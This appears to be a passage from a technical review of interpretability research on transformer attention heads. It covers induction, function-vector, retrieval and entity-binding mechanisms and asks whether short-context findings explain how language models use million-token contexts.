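However, in models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the older measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, more than function-vector heads did. This gap shrank as model size increased. The two papers conflict less than they seem to because induction heads help a model predict later tokens in ordinary text, while function-vector heads matter more when it has to infer a task from examples.

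The two mechanisms also seem to be related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which then declined. No head that ended up as an induction head had started with a high function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Suppressing induction during training would show whether function-vector heads can form without it.

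### Copying words instead of tokens

Literal induction copies one token at a time, so it doesn't explain how a model translates a word when the translation has a different number of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words.

Researchers looked for heads that carry more than the next token. They took a word made of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), placed it after a string of random tokens, and repeated the string. They then patched one head's output at the position just before the word should recur. A head that copies single tokens raises the probability of "w", while one that raises the probability of "ax" one step later is probably carrying the whole word. Patching had at most a third as much effect on later tokens in random strings, which suggests that these heads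 copy meaningful units and not just several tokens at once.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", token-level heads attend to its first token and concept-level heads attend to its last, where the model has already combined the pieces. In a single-token word these are the same token, so a needle made of such words can't distinguish the two kinds.

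Feucht and colleagues then ablated each kind in turn while the model copied or transformed a list of ten words. In Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| Task | Concept-level heads ablated | Token-level heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |

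This is better evidence than a single ablation, because each kind of head is necessary for a task that the model can still do without the other. The model can still copy English words after either ablation, because either kind of head can copy them. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but ablating token-level heads in Pythia 6.9B gave less clear results. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

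When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied. Llama 2 7B repeated a literary sentence with the phrases in a different order, dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list comprehension. They chose 32 because ablating too many heads stops the copying altogether, and they give these outputs as examples without measuring how often paraphrasing occurs. Still, an ablated model that keeps the meaning but loses the wording must be getting the meaning through something other than the ablated heads.

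### Matching by rhyme

A head can also copy literally while matching loosely. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe such a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model, in *HeadVis*. HeadVis is a tool for browsing what a head does across a large sample of text. It can also split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Features are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network has identified, and they often have a recognisable meaning.

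In one poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This wasn't literal induction, because "gleam" hadn't occurred before. The largest contribution to the attention score came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Only this matching, in the QK circuit, was loose. The head's output was ordinary copying, since it read a line break and promoted a line break.

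Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Heads in early layers more often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely.

### Repetition that depends on context

Literal induction is ambiguous for common words in long texts. "The" occurs tens of thousands of times in a million tokens of English, followed by thousands of different words. The induction rule doesn't determine which of these to copy, so an induction head needs some way to select one.

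Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested this with sequences that repeat at several levels. For example, a text might consist of the chunks "abc", "bca" and "cba" in random order. The letter after "c" is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, so a head's prediction has to depend on the current chunk. In a harder version, the chunks form larger repeating chunks.

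Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend only to successors from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers kept attending to all successors. When Saanum and colleagues zeroed the outputs of all induction heads, the accuracy of the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest lost much of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads did little harm.

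They then looked for the source of the extra information. In one model, head 4 in layer 13 always attends to the previous token. When they ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but almost lost the ability to pick those from the right context. In the simple circuit, this previous-token head would only add the identity of the preceding token to each token's representation. Other heads evidently still did that after the ablation, while head 4 had been passing on information about a longer stretch of text. A chain of previous-token heads can do this because each one copies forward what earlier heads have collected.

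The same later-layer heads helped in short English prompts. One prompt linked San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then said that the writer had seen the Alamo and liked "San". One adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early induction head attended to both about equally. These prompts also draw on facts about the two cities that the model learned in training, so they are weaker evidence of learning from context than the random sequences. The main synthetic sequences had only 256 or 512 tokens.

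### What a head does outside the test

All these studies choose heads by their behaviour on a particular task. Luger and colleagues warn that behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, and give two examples from Claude Haiku 3.5, each with a different kind of mismatch.

Earlier work had identified one head as part of the circuit that measures the width of a line of text. On broad data, the head did three unrelated things. It attended from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a split word to its beginning (from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability"), and from the last three digits of a year to the first. Its queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours. However, knowing these behaviours was not enough to fully predict where the head would attend. In a fixed prompt where only the year varied, it attended strongly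 for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a cutoff that nothing in the earlier analysis had suggested.

Another head had appeared to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but the texts where it was most active contained no such questions. It also helped classify sentiment and follow a dialogue between two speakers. Its outputs formed one continuous cloud, and its key matrix mapped many different features for relevant content close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, finding and copying the content the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they lack a description precise enough to test against every example.

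A third head shows that attention weights can easily mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, its attention weight from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase was 0.87. A head in an earlier layer had written information about Zambia at the position of "a", and the third head was comparing countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08.

Retrieval heads may also behave in unexpected ways, since researchers usually identify them with needle-in-a-haystack tests. Luger and colleagues also note that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less.

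### Longer contexts in training and in use

Longer contexts can delay the formation of induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal two-layer model that reads N pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must give its label. They proved that only 19 combinations of its parameters ever change during training, and found that three of them make up the induction head. These emerge in a fixed order:

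1. The output layer learns to promote whatever the second head reads, in a time proportional to N.
2. The second head learns to match the item with its label, in a time proportional to N².
3. The first head learns to attend from each label to the item before it, also in a time proportional to N².

The model learns the previous-token head last, even though this head acts before the second one. Until it is trained, the previous-token head spreads its attention evenly, so each label receives information about its item only in proportion to 1/N. The second head also starts with about 1/N of its weight on the right label. The second head's training signal is therefore proportional to 1/N², so doubling the context length quadruples the time it takes to learn.

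Going from 4,096 tokens to a million is very unlikely to make induction heads take about 60,000 times as long to form in practice, although the proof implies this if taken literally. The proof assumes that every training text has the same number of pairs, that only the answer counts in the loss, and that the answer always belongs to the last pair. Ordinary training computes the loss at every position, including early ones with few competing tokens. Repeated words in natural text also tend to cluster, which Muşat and colleagues suggest shortens the effective context. Developers usually train with context windows of a few thousand tokens before extending them, so the heads have probably formed by then. The proof gives another reason to train in that order, since it implies that induction heads form faster in shorter contexts.

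Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, measured how much ablating attention heads harms trained models at each position of a 4,096-token text. They compared an ordinary three-billion-parameter model with a grown model, built by repeatedly duplicating layers during training, and a looped model, which runs one block of layers twice. In each, they ablated 9% of the heads, chosen by either induction score or function-vector score, and excluded the top heads on the other score, as Yin and Steinhardt had done.

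After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads at first did more harm than removing induction heads. That harm then stayed roughly level, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Removing induction heads eventually did more harm in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model. For few-shot tasks, function-vector heads mattered more in all three models, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt.

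The rising curve makes sense because a later position has more earlier text that could contain a repeated pattern. But the curve doesn't show how far back the heads attend, since an induction head at position 4,000 may be copying from only 50 tokens earlier. Sorting the predicted tokens by their distance from the previous occurrence of the same pattern would distinguish nearby copying from long-range copying.

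The grown model also shows that training can strongly shape these circuits. Kapl and colleagues traced ten of its 12 strongest induction heads back through the duplications to two heads in the original four-layer model. Both already had high induction scores before the first duplication.

### Retrieving an entity by position, word or pointer

Many questions about a text require a model to connect two entities. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", the model has to answer "tea" when asked what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine three ways of making this connection.

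They separated them by activation patching. A second prompt put Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asked what Ann loves. They took the vector at the last token of that prompt, in the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the first prompt. The model's new answer depends on what the vector contains:

| Mechanism | Information in the vector | Answer in the first prompt |
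|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The lexical mechanism is closely related to induction, because a later token carries information about an earlier one and the query matches that information. It fails in the other direction. If the question is who loves pie, the causal mask prevents the vector at "Ann" from containing "pie", which comes later. The model then relies more on the reflexive mechanism, which first obtains a pointer to "Ann" and then uses it to find the name.

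Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked whether the patched vector contained the answer itself by using a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. The model did not output "cod", so the vector held a pointer to a word that was missing from the first prompt. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod".

Earlier studies had mostly tested lists of two or three clauses, where position explains the answers well. With 20 clauses, position still explained the answers at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% of those in the middle, where the model often confused neighbouring clauses. A formula that combines all three mechanisms matched Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from assigning every clause equal probability. The same broad pattern appeared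 in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested Gemma 2 2B with up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses. The lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first clause. They suggest that this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long text. However, Google trained Gemma 2 on texts of at most 8,192 tokens, so unfamiliar rotary angles may have contributed at the greatest length. Repeating the test in a model with a longer context window would avoid this problem.

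### When a broader definition stops being testable

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that heads in large models go beyond literal copying and complete patterns of the form A* B* … A → B, where A* is similar to A and B* to B "in some space". If researchers choose that space after looking at the attention weights, almost any head that reads one token and promotes a related one will fit the pattern.

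The hypothesis is testable only if researchers decide beforehand what counts as a match, which token the head should then read and what it should write. Concept-level induction meets this standard because it predicts attention to the end of a word and makes different predictions for random tokens. Induction over hierarchical sequences also meets it, because Saanum and colleagues built the sequences and so knew the right successor in advance. Some induction heads failed their test.

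The rhyme interpretation of one head's features is plausible, and new words could test it. "Scheme" rhymes with "gleam" but is spelled differently, while "bread" shares the "ea" but not the sound. If the head matches sounds, it should attend to a line break after "scheme" and ignore one after "bread". The interpretation of the answer-selection head can't yet be tested this way, because "relevant content" is defined only by the features the head responds to, so a surprising example could always count as relevant.

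Whether induction explains most in-context learning also depends on how that learning is measured. For few-shot accuracy, Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are strong evidence against literal induction as the main explanation in models above a billion parameters. The claim would still hold if function-vector heads counted as a fuzzy kind of induction, but induction would then no longer require copying, because these heads can supply the task even when their output is the same for every prompt.

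## Whether short-context accounts explain long-context use

Researchers found most of the heads described so far in prompts of a few thousand tokens or fewer, while the leading models now accept a million. The claim that these heads also explain how a model uses a very long text rests on five premises:

1. The heads found in short prompts are the ones at work in long prompts.
2. Their queries still match the right keys over long distances and among many competing tokens.
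3. A model that has found the right text can use it as well as it would in a short prompt.
4. Results on needle tests carry over to real documents.
5. The known heads are all that matter.

The first two are enough to explain how a model copies one fact out of a long text, but we need all five to explain how it answers a question about a whole book or a large program.

### The same heads, but perhaps not the same signals

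Findings on retrieval heads are good evidence that a model keeps using the same heads as its context gets longer. Almost all the retrieval heads that Tokui and colleagues found before context extension were still retrieval heads afterwards. In models that read images, disabling heads found in short texts also disrupted retrieval in long ones.

A circuit can also stay in the same place when the input gets harder. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated heads in three Qwen2.5 and three Pythia models while they completed sentences such as "The capital of France is". In each Qwen2.5 model, ablating a single head removed at least 80% of the accuracy, and the same head mattered most for both easy and hard facts. Pythia 6.9B was less stable, since an equal loss required ablating 4 heads on the facts this model knew and 93 on the easier facts that all three Pythia models knew.

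However, the Qwen2.5 result may be weak evidence about how models recall facts. In the two larger models, the crucial head is in the first layer, where six or seven heads share one set of keys and values. Disabling it probably disrupts nearly everything the later layers do. Venkatesh's control ablations were in other layers, so they don't rule this out. The study also varied the difficulty of the facts but not the length of the prompt.

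The same head can take part in different computations, too. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Their method, ACC++, traces why a head attends to a particular token:

1. It splits the output of every earlier component into the directions that the head's QK circuit responds to.
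2. It removes the most influential pieces one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
3. It repeats this for the components that wrote those pieces, working back towards the input.

Each circuit is traced from a single run of the model on one prompt. The circuits for Gemma 2 2B averaged 87 components and 215 links.

Different wordings of this task produced different circuits. In GPT-2, the circuit depended on the order of the two names, and in Pythia 160M, it depended on smaller details of the wording. Across four languages, the models reused many components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. Heads found in both short and long prompts may therefore receive different information in each. Tracing the same question with ACC++ in a short text and a long one would test this directly.

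Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few passages of a model's written reasoning. They found different heads at different text lengths, and the heads became harder to identify as the text grew. This is weak evidence against a fixed set of heads, because they picked heads by how concentrated the attention was. A small change in concentration can change which head ranks first even if all the heads behave much as before.

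### Matching over distance and among competitors

Some models can find the right passage in prompts of up to a million tokens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a retrieval test with between 512,000 and a million tokens. It is not yet known whether such models find the passage by the same kind of matching that researchers measured in short prompts.

That matching can't continue unchanged over much longer distances. In Bayram's experiments with OLMo 2, retrieval at 4,096 tokens depended on the 16 slowest rotary pairs, which hardly turn over that distance. Over 300,000 tokens, the fastest of the 16 would make two and a half turns, and 12 would turn by more than a quarter of a circle. Beyond a quarter turn, a match in a pair no longer reliably raises the attention score. Developers who build a model for such lengths slow these pairs down and train the model further, so its heads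 may well match correctly. But that success would depend on the new frequencies and the extra training, so the measurement at 4,096 tokens doesn't predict it.

BlockSearch shows that competition can make retrieval fail even when distance stays fixed. The same layer handled retrieval in small and large collections, but it failed almost completely with 10,000 documents. A model can therefore keep using the same heads in long prompts but lose the ability they provided in short ones.

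### Finding the text and using it

Once a head has written a fact into the current vector, later layers' processing should not depend on how far away the fact was. An intervention by Zhu and colleagues supports this. In fairly short prompts with 20 documents, making contextual heads attend more to the one relevant document was enough for the model to do at least as well as when the prompt contained only that document.

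Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the same idea with longer prompts. They took problems that models can often solve in a short prompt and split each one into evidence and a question. The evidence went at the beginning, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The four tasks were:

- adding three of 50 variables whose values the evidence lists,
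- school mathematics, with worked steps included in the evidence,
- general knowledge questions with four options, from MMLU,
- writing short Python functions.

In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and the question, and only exact copies counted as correct. With essays by Paul Graham as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the general knowledge problems exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2 percentage points. Mistral 7B recited 99% of the variable lists, yet its accuracy at adding the variables fell from 68% to 2%. Llama's accuracy on the same addition task had already dropped from 96% to 37% with only 7,500 tokens of essays.

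Mistral's rate of exact recitation on general knowledge fell from 97.4% to 68.5% at 30,000 tokens, close to the model's 32,000-token limit.

To test whether the essays were distracting the models, Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. They then masked the filler completely, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. In a fourth version, they put the blanks before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

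| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays between | Blanks between | Masked filler between | Blanks before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, code | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
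| Mistral, mathematics | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, general knowledge | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, code | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

The individual numbers are noisy. Each experiment ran once, and the accuracy without filler varied by up to 6 points between versions. With masked filler, Llama lost 70 points on the sums at 26,250 tokens but only 50 at 30,000. The paper also reports Llama's loss on code with blanks as 19.4 points in the text but 31.7 in the table. Still, all 32 changes are negative, so the overall effect is real in these two models.

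Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, regardless of retrieval. The masked version suggests a narrower explanation. The model can't attend to masked filler, so the filler doesn't compete with the evidence for attention, and RoPE depends only on the distances between tokens. The masked prompt therefore differs from the short one essentially only in the distance from the question to the evidence. The losses in that column suggest that matching gets worse as this distance grows, which would be a failure of retrieval.

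Distance from the question can't explain the losses of 7 to 20 points in the last column, where the evidence is next to the question. They could come from attention going to the 30,000 blanks, or from the greater distance to the attention sink at the start. Masking the blanks in front of the evidence would help separate these two explanations. A model with RoPE should then behave almost exactly as it does on the short prompt.

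The recitation test is also easier than it looks. Its prompt ends with the heading "Problem Description", which also appears directly above the evidence, so an induction head can match the two headings and then copy token by token. To add three variables out of 50, the model has to attend to three particular places in the list. It could therefore recite the whole list perfectly and still read the wrong values when adding. Recording the attention weights while the model solves the problem would show whether this happens.

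One example is harder to explain as failed retrieval, because the model found the number it needed and then failed to use it. The prompt contained x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 blanks and the question. The model wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, with that value still nearby in its own output, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

Larger models of the time lost much less. With 30,000 blanks between evidence and question, GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost 7.0 points in mathematics, 3.1 in code and 1.0 in general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points in general knowledge and gained 6.2 in mathematics. The figures for Claude are probably faulty, because they are identical for sums and code at every length, and the reported loss of 67.6 points in general knowledge would put the model well below chance.

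Du and colleagues also tried having the model recite the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that text. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. About 6 points of the gain were unrelated to length, since the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler. For GPT-4o, it improved one of RULER's question-answering tasks by up to 4 points. The method works whether long prompts disrupt finding the relevant text or using it, because the new prompt removes both the filler and the distance.

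### From needles to real documents

Needle tests measure whether a model can find one sentence on request, which it must also do to answer questions about a real document such as a contract. Disabling the attention heads identified with these tests also lowered scores on questions about news articles. Still, a good needle score doesn't ensure good performance on real documents. MSA-4B, for example, was nearly perfect on needle tests but usually failed to find the right document in a large collection.

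Position is one reason for such gaps. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models use information near the beginning or end of a text better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Rosser and colleagues link the advantage at the start to over-squashing, the loss of information when a model compresses many tokens into one vector. Early tokens are less affected because more later positions can pass on their information. Information near the end has a short way to travel.

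Weaker recall from the middle of the context matters more when a model must combine several facts from a document than when it must retrieve only one. Suppose a model finds a fact 95% of the time near either end of the context and 60% of the time in the middle. If an answer needs three facts from the middle, and the model finds each independently, it will find all three only 22% of the time.

Position can't be the whole problem, since accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues put the evidence in either of the two best places, at the very beginning or right before the question.

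The best recent models have largely closed the gap on harder retrieval tests. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes MRCR as a test in which the model reads a long artificial conversation with several similar requests and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. Matching content isn't enough to find the right reply, because several passages match equally well. In GraphWalks, the model reads a long list of connections between points. In the "parents" version it must identify which points lead directly to a given one, and in the breadth-first version it must follow connections outwards step by step. The GraphWalks scores are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Agentpedia reports them.

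| Test | Tokens | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 8 needles | 256,000–512,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5 | GPT-6 Astra: 100.0 |
| MRCR, 8 needles | 512,000–1 million | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8 | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | 256,000 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 |
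| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.3 | Claude Mythos 5: 97.5 |

Both companies have since released newer models, covered in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, so the best current scores may be higher.

An average of 96.3% leaves little room for much lower accuracy in the middle of the context, at least on this kind of text. The GraphWalks scores suggest that chained look-ups remain difficult. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 was nearly perfect at direct look-ups but scored about 18 points lower on the breadth-first task, where it had to use the result of one look-up to make the next. Some of that gap would exist in a short prompt too, but the breadth-first score also fell by almost 12 points as the text grew from 256,000 tokens to a million.

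These results show that the best models can retrieve information from long contexts, but not how they do it. OpenAI reports the best score across reasoning-effort settings, so the model may have written out passages before answering, much as in Du and colleagues' remedy. If so, it may have solved much of the task by attending to text it had just written. The tests are also still artificial, because in a real document nobody has marked the relevant passages, and two chapters may contradict each other.

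### What the known heads leave out

The strongest evidence that the known heads are enough to explain long-context use comes from ablations. Disabling retrieval heads can destroy retrieval, while disabling the same number of random heads doesn't affect it. But under DuoAttention, half of Llama 3's heads needed access to distant text, and most of those heads don't pass the copying test for retrieval heads.

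Some of the labels may also be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and had it re-examine components from six published circuits. Earlier researchers had labelled one of these components, head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia 160M, a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently show the head attending to the previous token, so Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In a circuit of 64 heads in LLaMA 7B that tracks which object is in which box, several heads also did not consistently behave as described. These were short prompts and simple tasks, and if a label covers less than half of what a head does there, the head's behaviour in a long document is even harder to predict.

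It is also unclear whether short-context accounts explain how models learn from many examples. A million-token prompt can hold 20,000 examples of 50 tokens each. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, which suggest that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads, used prompts with about ten examples. Their result may not hold for thousands, because a model with a longer list could succeed either by copying the answer from the most similar example or by averaging over all of them. Copying in this way resembles induction and gets more useful as the list grows.

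Spreading attention widely helps when the model needs to average over many examples. If each example contributes the same task information plus independent noise, going from 10 examples to 1,000 reduces the noise in the average by a factor of ten. Diluted attention would then help the model infer a rule, even though it makes a single fact harder to find. Ablating both kinds of head with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples would show whether their importance changes with the number of examples.

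Short-context accounts explain even less about newer architectures. Most layers of Kimi K3, for example, use linear attention, so the usual tests for sinks and retrieval heads don't apply to them. All these lists also omit feed-forward blocks, which do much of the processing between attention steps.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

The obvious way to settle these questions, recording what every head does in a long prompt, takes terabytes of storage. At 100,000 tokens, one head's attention matrix has 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁰ entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so a full record takes about 20 terabytes. Half the entries are zero because of the causal mask, and omitting them reduces the record to about 10 terabytes. At a million tokens, the full record is a hundred times larger, about 2,000 terabytes.

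Models can run at these lengths because software such as FlashAttention computes the attention matrix in small blocks without storing all of it. Recording the weights from a single position takes little memory. The last token's weights over 100,000 tokens take up 0.2 megabytes per head, or about 205 megabytes for all 1,024 heads. Researchers can therefore look for retrieval heads in long texts, since they need only the positions where the model writes its answer. But they miss information that travels through intermediate positions, which could be anywhere in the text.

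Causal tests also take a lot of compute, because patching heads one by one means running the model over the whole prompt once per head, or 1,024 times for a model with 1,024 heads. Rosser and colleagues note that many recent studies leave even prompts of more than 100 tokens to future work.

Their proposal, Sparse Tracing, is to record only the strongest connections. The algorithm they use for this, Stream, adapts an earlier method for speeding up attention. It first divides the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens (roughly a sentence) or 128 (roughly a paragraph). For each block of queries in each head, it then searches for the k most relevant blocks of keys:

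1. It divides the earlier text into k equal stretches.
2. It cuts every stretch in half and scores each half by the largest query-key product in that half's first block.
3. It keeps the k best halves and discards the rest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until each stretch is a single block.

A text of 100,000 tokens contains 3,125 blocks of 32 tokens. With k = 8, the search begins with eight stretches of about 390 blocks each and needs nine rounds. Each round scores 16 halves, for a total of 144 comparisons instead of 3,125. Stream then runs the model with only the selected connections and looks for the smallest k at which the model still produces its original next two tokens. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, and computing time grows only slightly faster than that.

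Rosser and colleagues tried Stream on two small models. Stream removed 97% to 99% of the connections in reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens by a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and used 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full matrices. The passages that later text attended to most were still visible, including the problem statement, the final answer and, in longer reasoning, plans and self-checks. Some of the attention to the problem statement may be an attention-sink effect, because the statement comes first.

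In needle tests with Gemma 3 1B, at lengths of up to 20,000 tokens, the path from the needle to the answer remained after 90% to 96% of connections were removed. In a 1,000-token text, the model found the needle with k = 6 but not with k = 3, so the researchers subtracted one set of connections from the other. Information from the needle, which was in the middle of the text, seemed to reach the output along two routes, one through two intermediate blocks and the other through the last few blocks before the answer. Recording only the last position would have missed the earlier steps on both routes.

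Pruning can also hide some of what the original model does. Stream scores a long stretch of text by its first block, so it can discard a relevant sentence without scoring it. It also removes the many weak connections that together make up dilution. The softmax then divides the weight among far fewer tokens, so a pruned model could succeed where the original fails, as BlockSearch did with document routing. The value of k is also the same at every position, although later positions have more preceding text. With stronger pruning, the model began to miss needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens, where unpruned models usually do well.

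Matching two tokens is a weak test of a long answer, although Rosser and colleagues found that the model typically reproduced the rest once it got two right. They make no causal claims and leave out the feed-forward blocks. Their method could in principle handle a million tokens, but they tested it only up to 20,000.

### A question about a codebase

In an invented example, a model is given a 300,000-token codebase for an online shop, followed by the question "How long can a failed payment keep an order open?" The answer depends on three files. At token 20,000, the payment code retries failed payments under a plan called "standard". At token 140,000, a settings file defines "standard" as five attempts, each followed by a wait of length SLOW. At token 260,000, a third file sets SLOW to 600 seconds. The answer is 5 × 600 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

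Suppose the model writes out its reasoning.

| Step | Closest account | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the tokens within each file, such as "standard" with the retries | Previous-token heads, entity binding | Partly explained |
| Find the payment code from the question | Query-focused heads, heads that retrieve by meaning | Partly explained |
| Write down the name "standard" | Retrieval heads that copy | Explained |
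| Find the "standard" that belongs to payment retries | Induction heads that depend on context | Partly explained |
| Find SLOW and copy 600 | Literal induction, retrieval heads | Explained |
| Multiply 5 by 600 | None of the attention accounts | Unexplained |
| Make sure that no other file changes these values | None | Unexplained |

The last look-up is the easiest to explain because SLOW is a rare name, the model has just written it, and its definition is about 40,000 tokens back, within the range of the needle tests by Wu and colleagues. Copying "standard" is similar once a head has located it.

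Finding the payment code is harder because the question may share few words with it, and a shop's codebase mentions payments in hundreds of places. Query-focused heads did well on comparable searches at 128,000 tokens, but the payment code is 280,000 tokens away. The NoLiMa ablations of heads that retrieve by meaning stopped at 5,000 tokens.

The word "standard", by contrast, matches exactly but may occur in dozens of files. Saanum and colleagues found induction heads that use context to choose among repeated patterns, but in sequences of a few hundred tokens. Research on code offers little evidence at this scale. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of attention patterns from models completing Java code, and used them to predict with 55% to 70% accuracy whether a completion would be correct. They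 cut every context to 256 tokens, less than a thousandth of this codebase.

Checking that nothing overrides the values is a different kind of task. If another file sets SLOW to 60 for some customers, a head can find that line in the usual way. If there is no such line, there is no key to match, and the model has to infer the line's absence from failed searches, which none of the known heads does.

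The explanation covers less if the model has to answer immediately, without writing notes. It must then find "standard", use it to find SLOW, and use that to find 600, all in one pass through its layers. The retrieval experiments described here don't cover three dependent searches in a row, so most of the middle of the table would be unexplained.

A coding agent may not need to use attention to search a long context. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra in Codex can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. An agent can also search the codebase for SLOW and read only the three relevant files. Its prompt might then be only a few thousand tokens long, a length at which the short-context accounts are better supported, but a search program, rather than attention, would have searched the 280,000 tokens.
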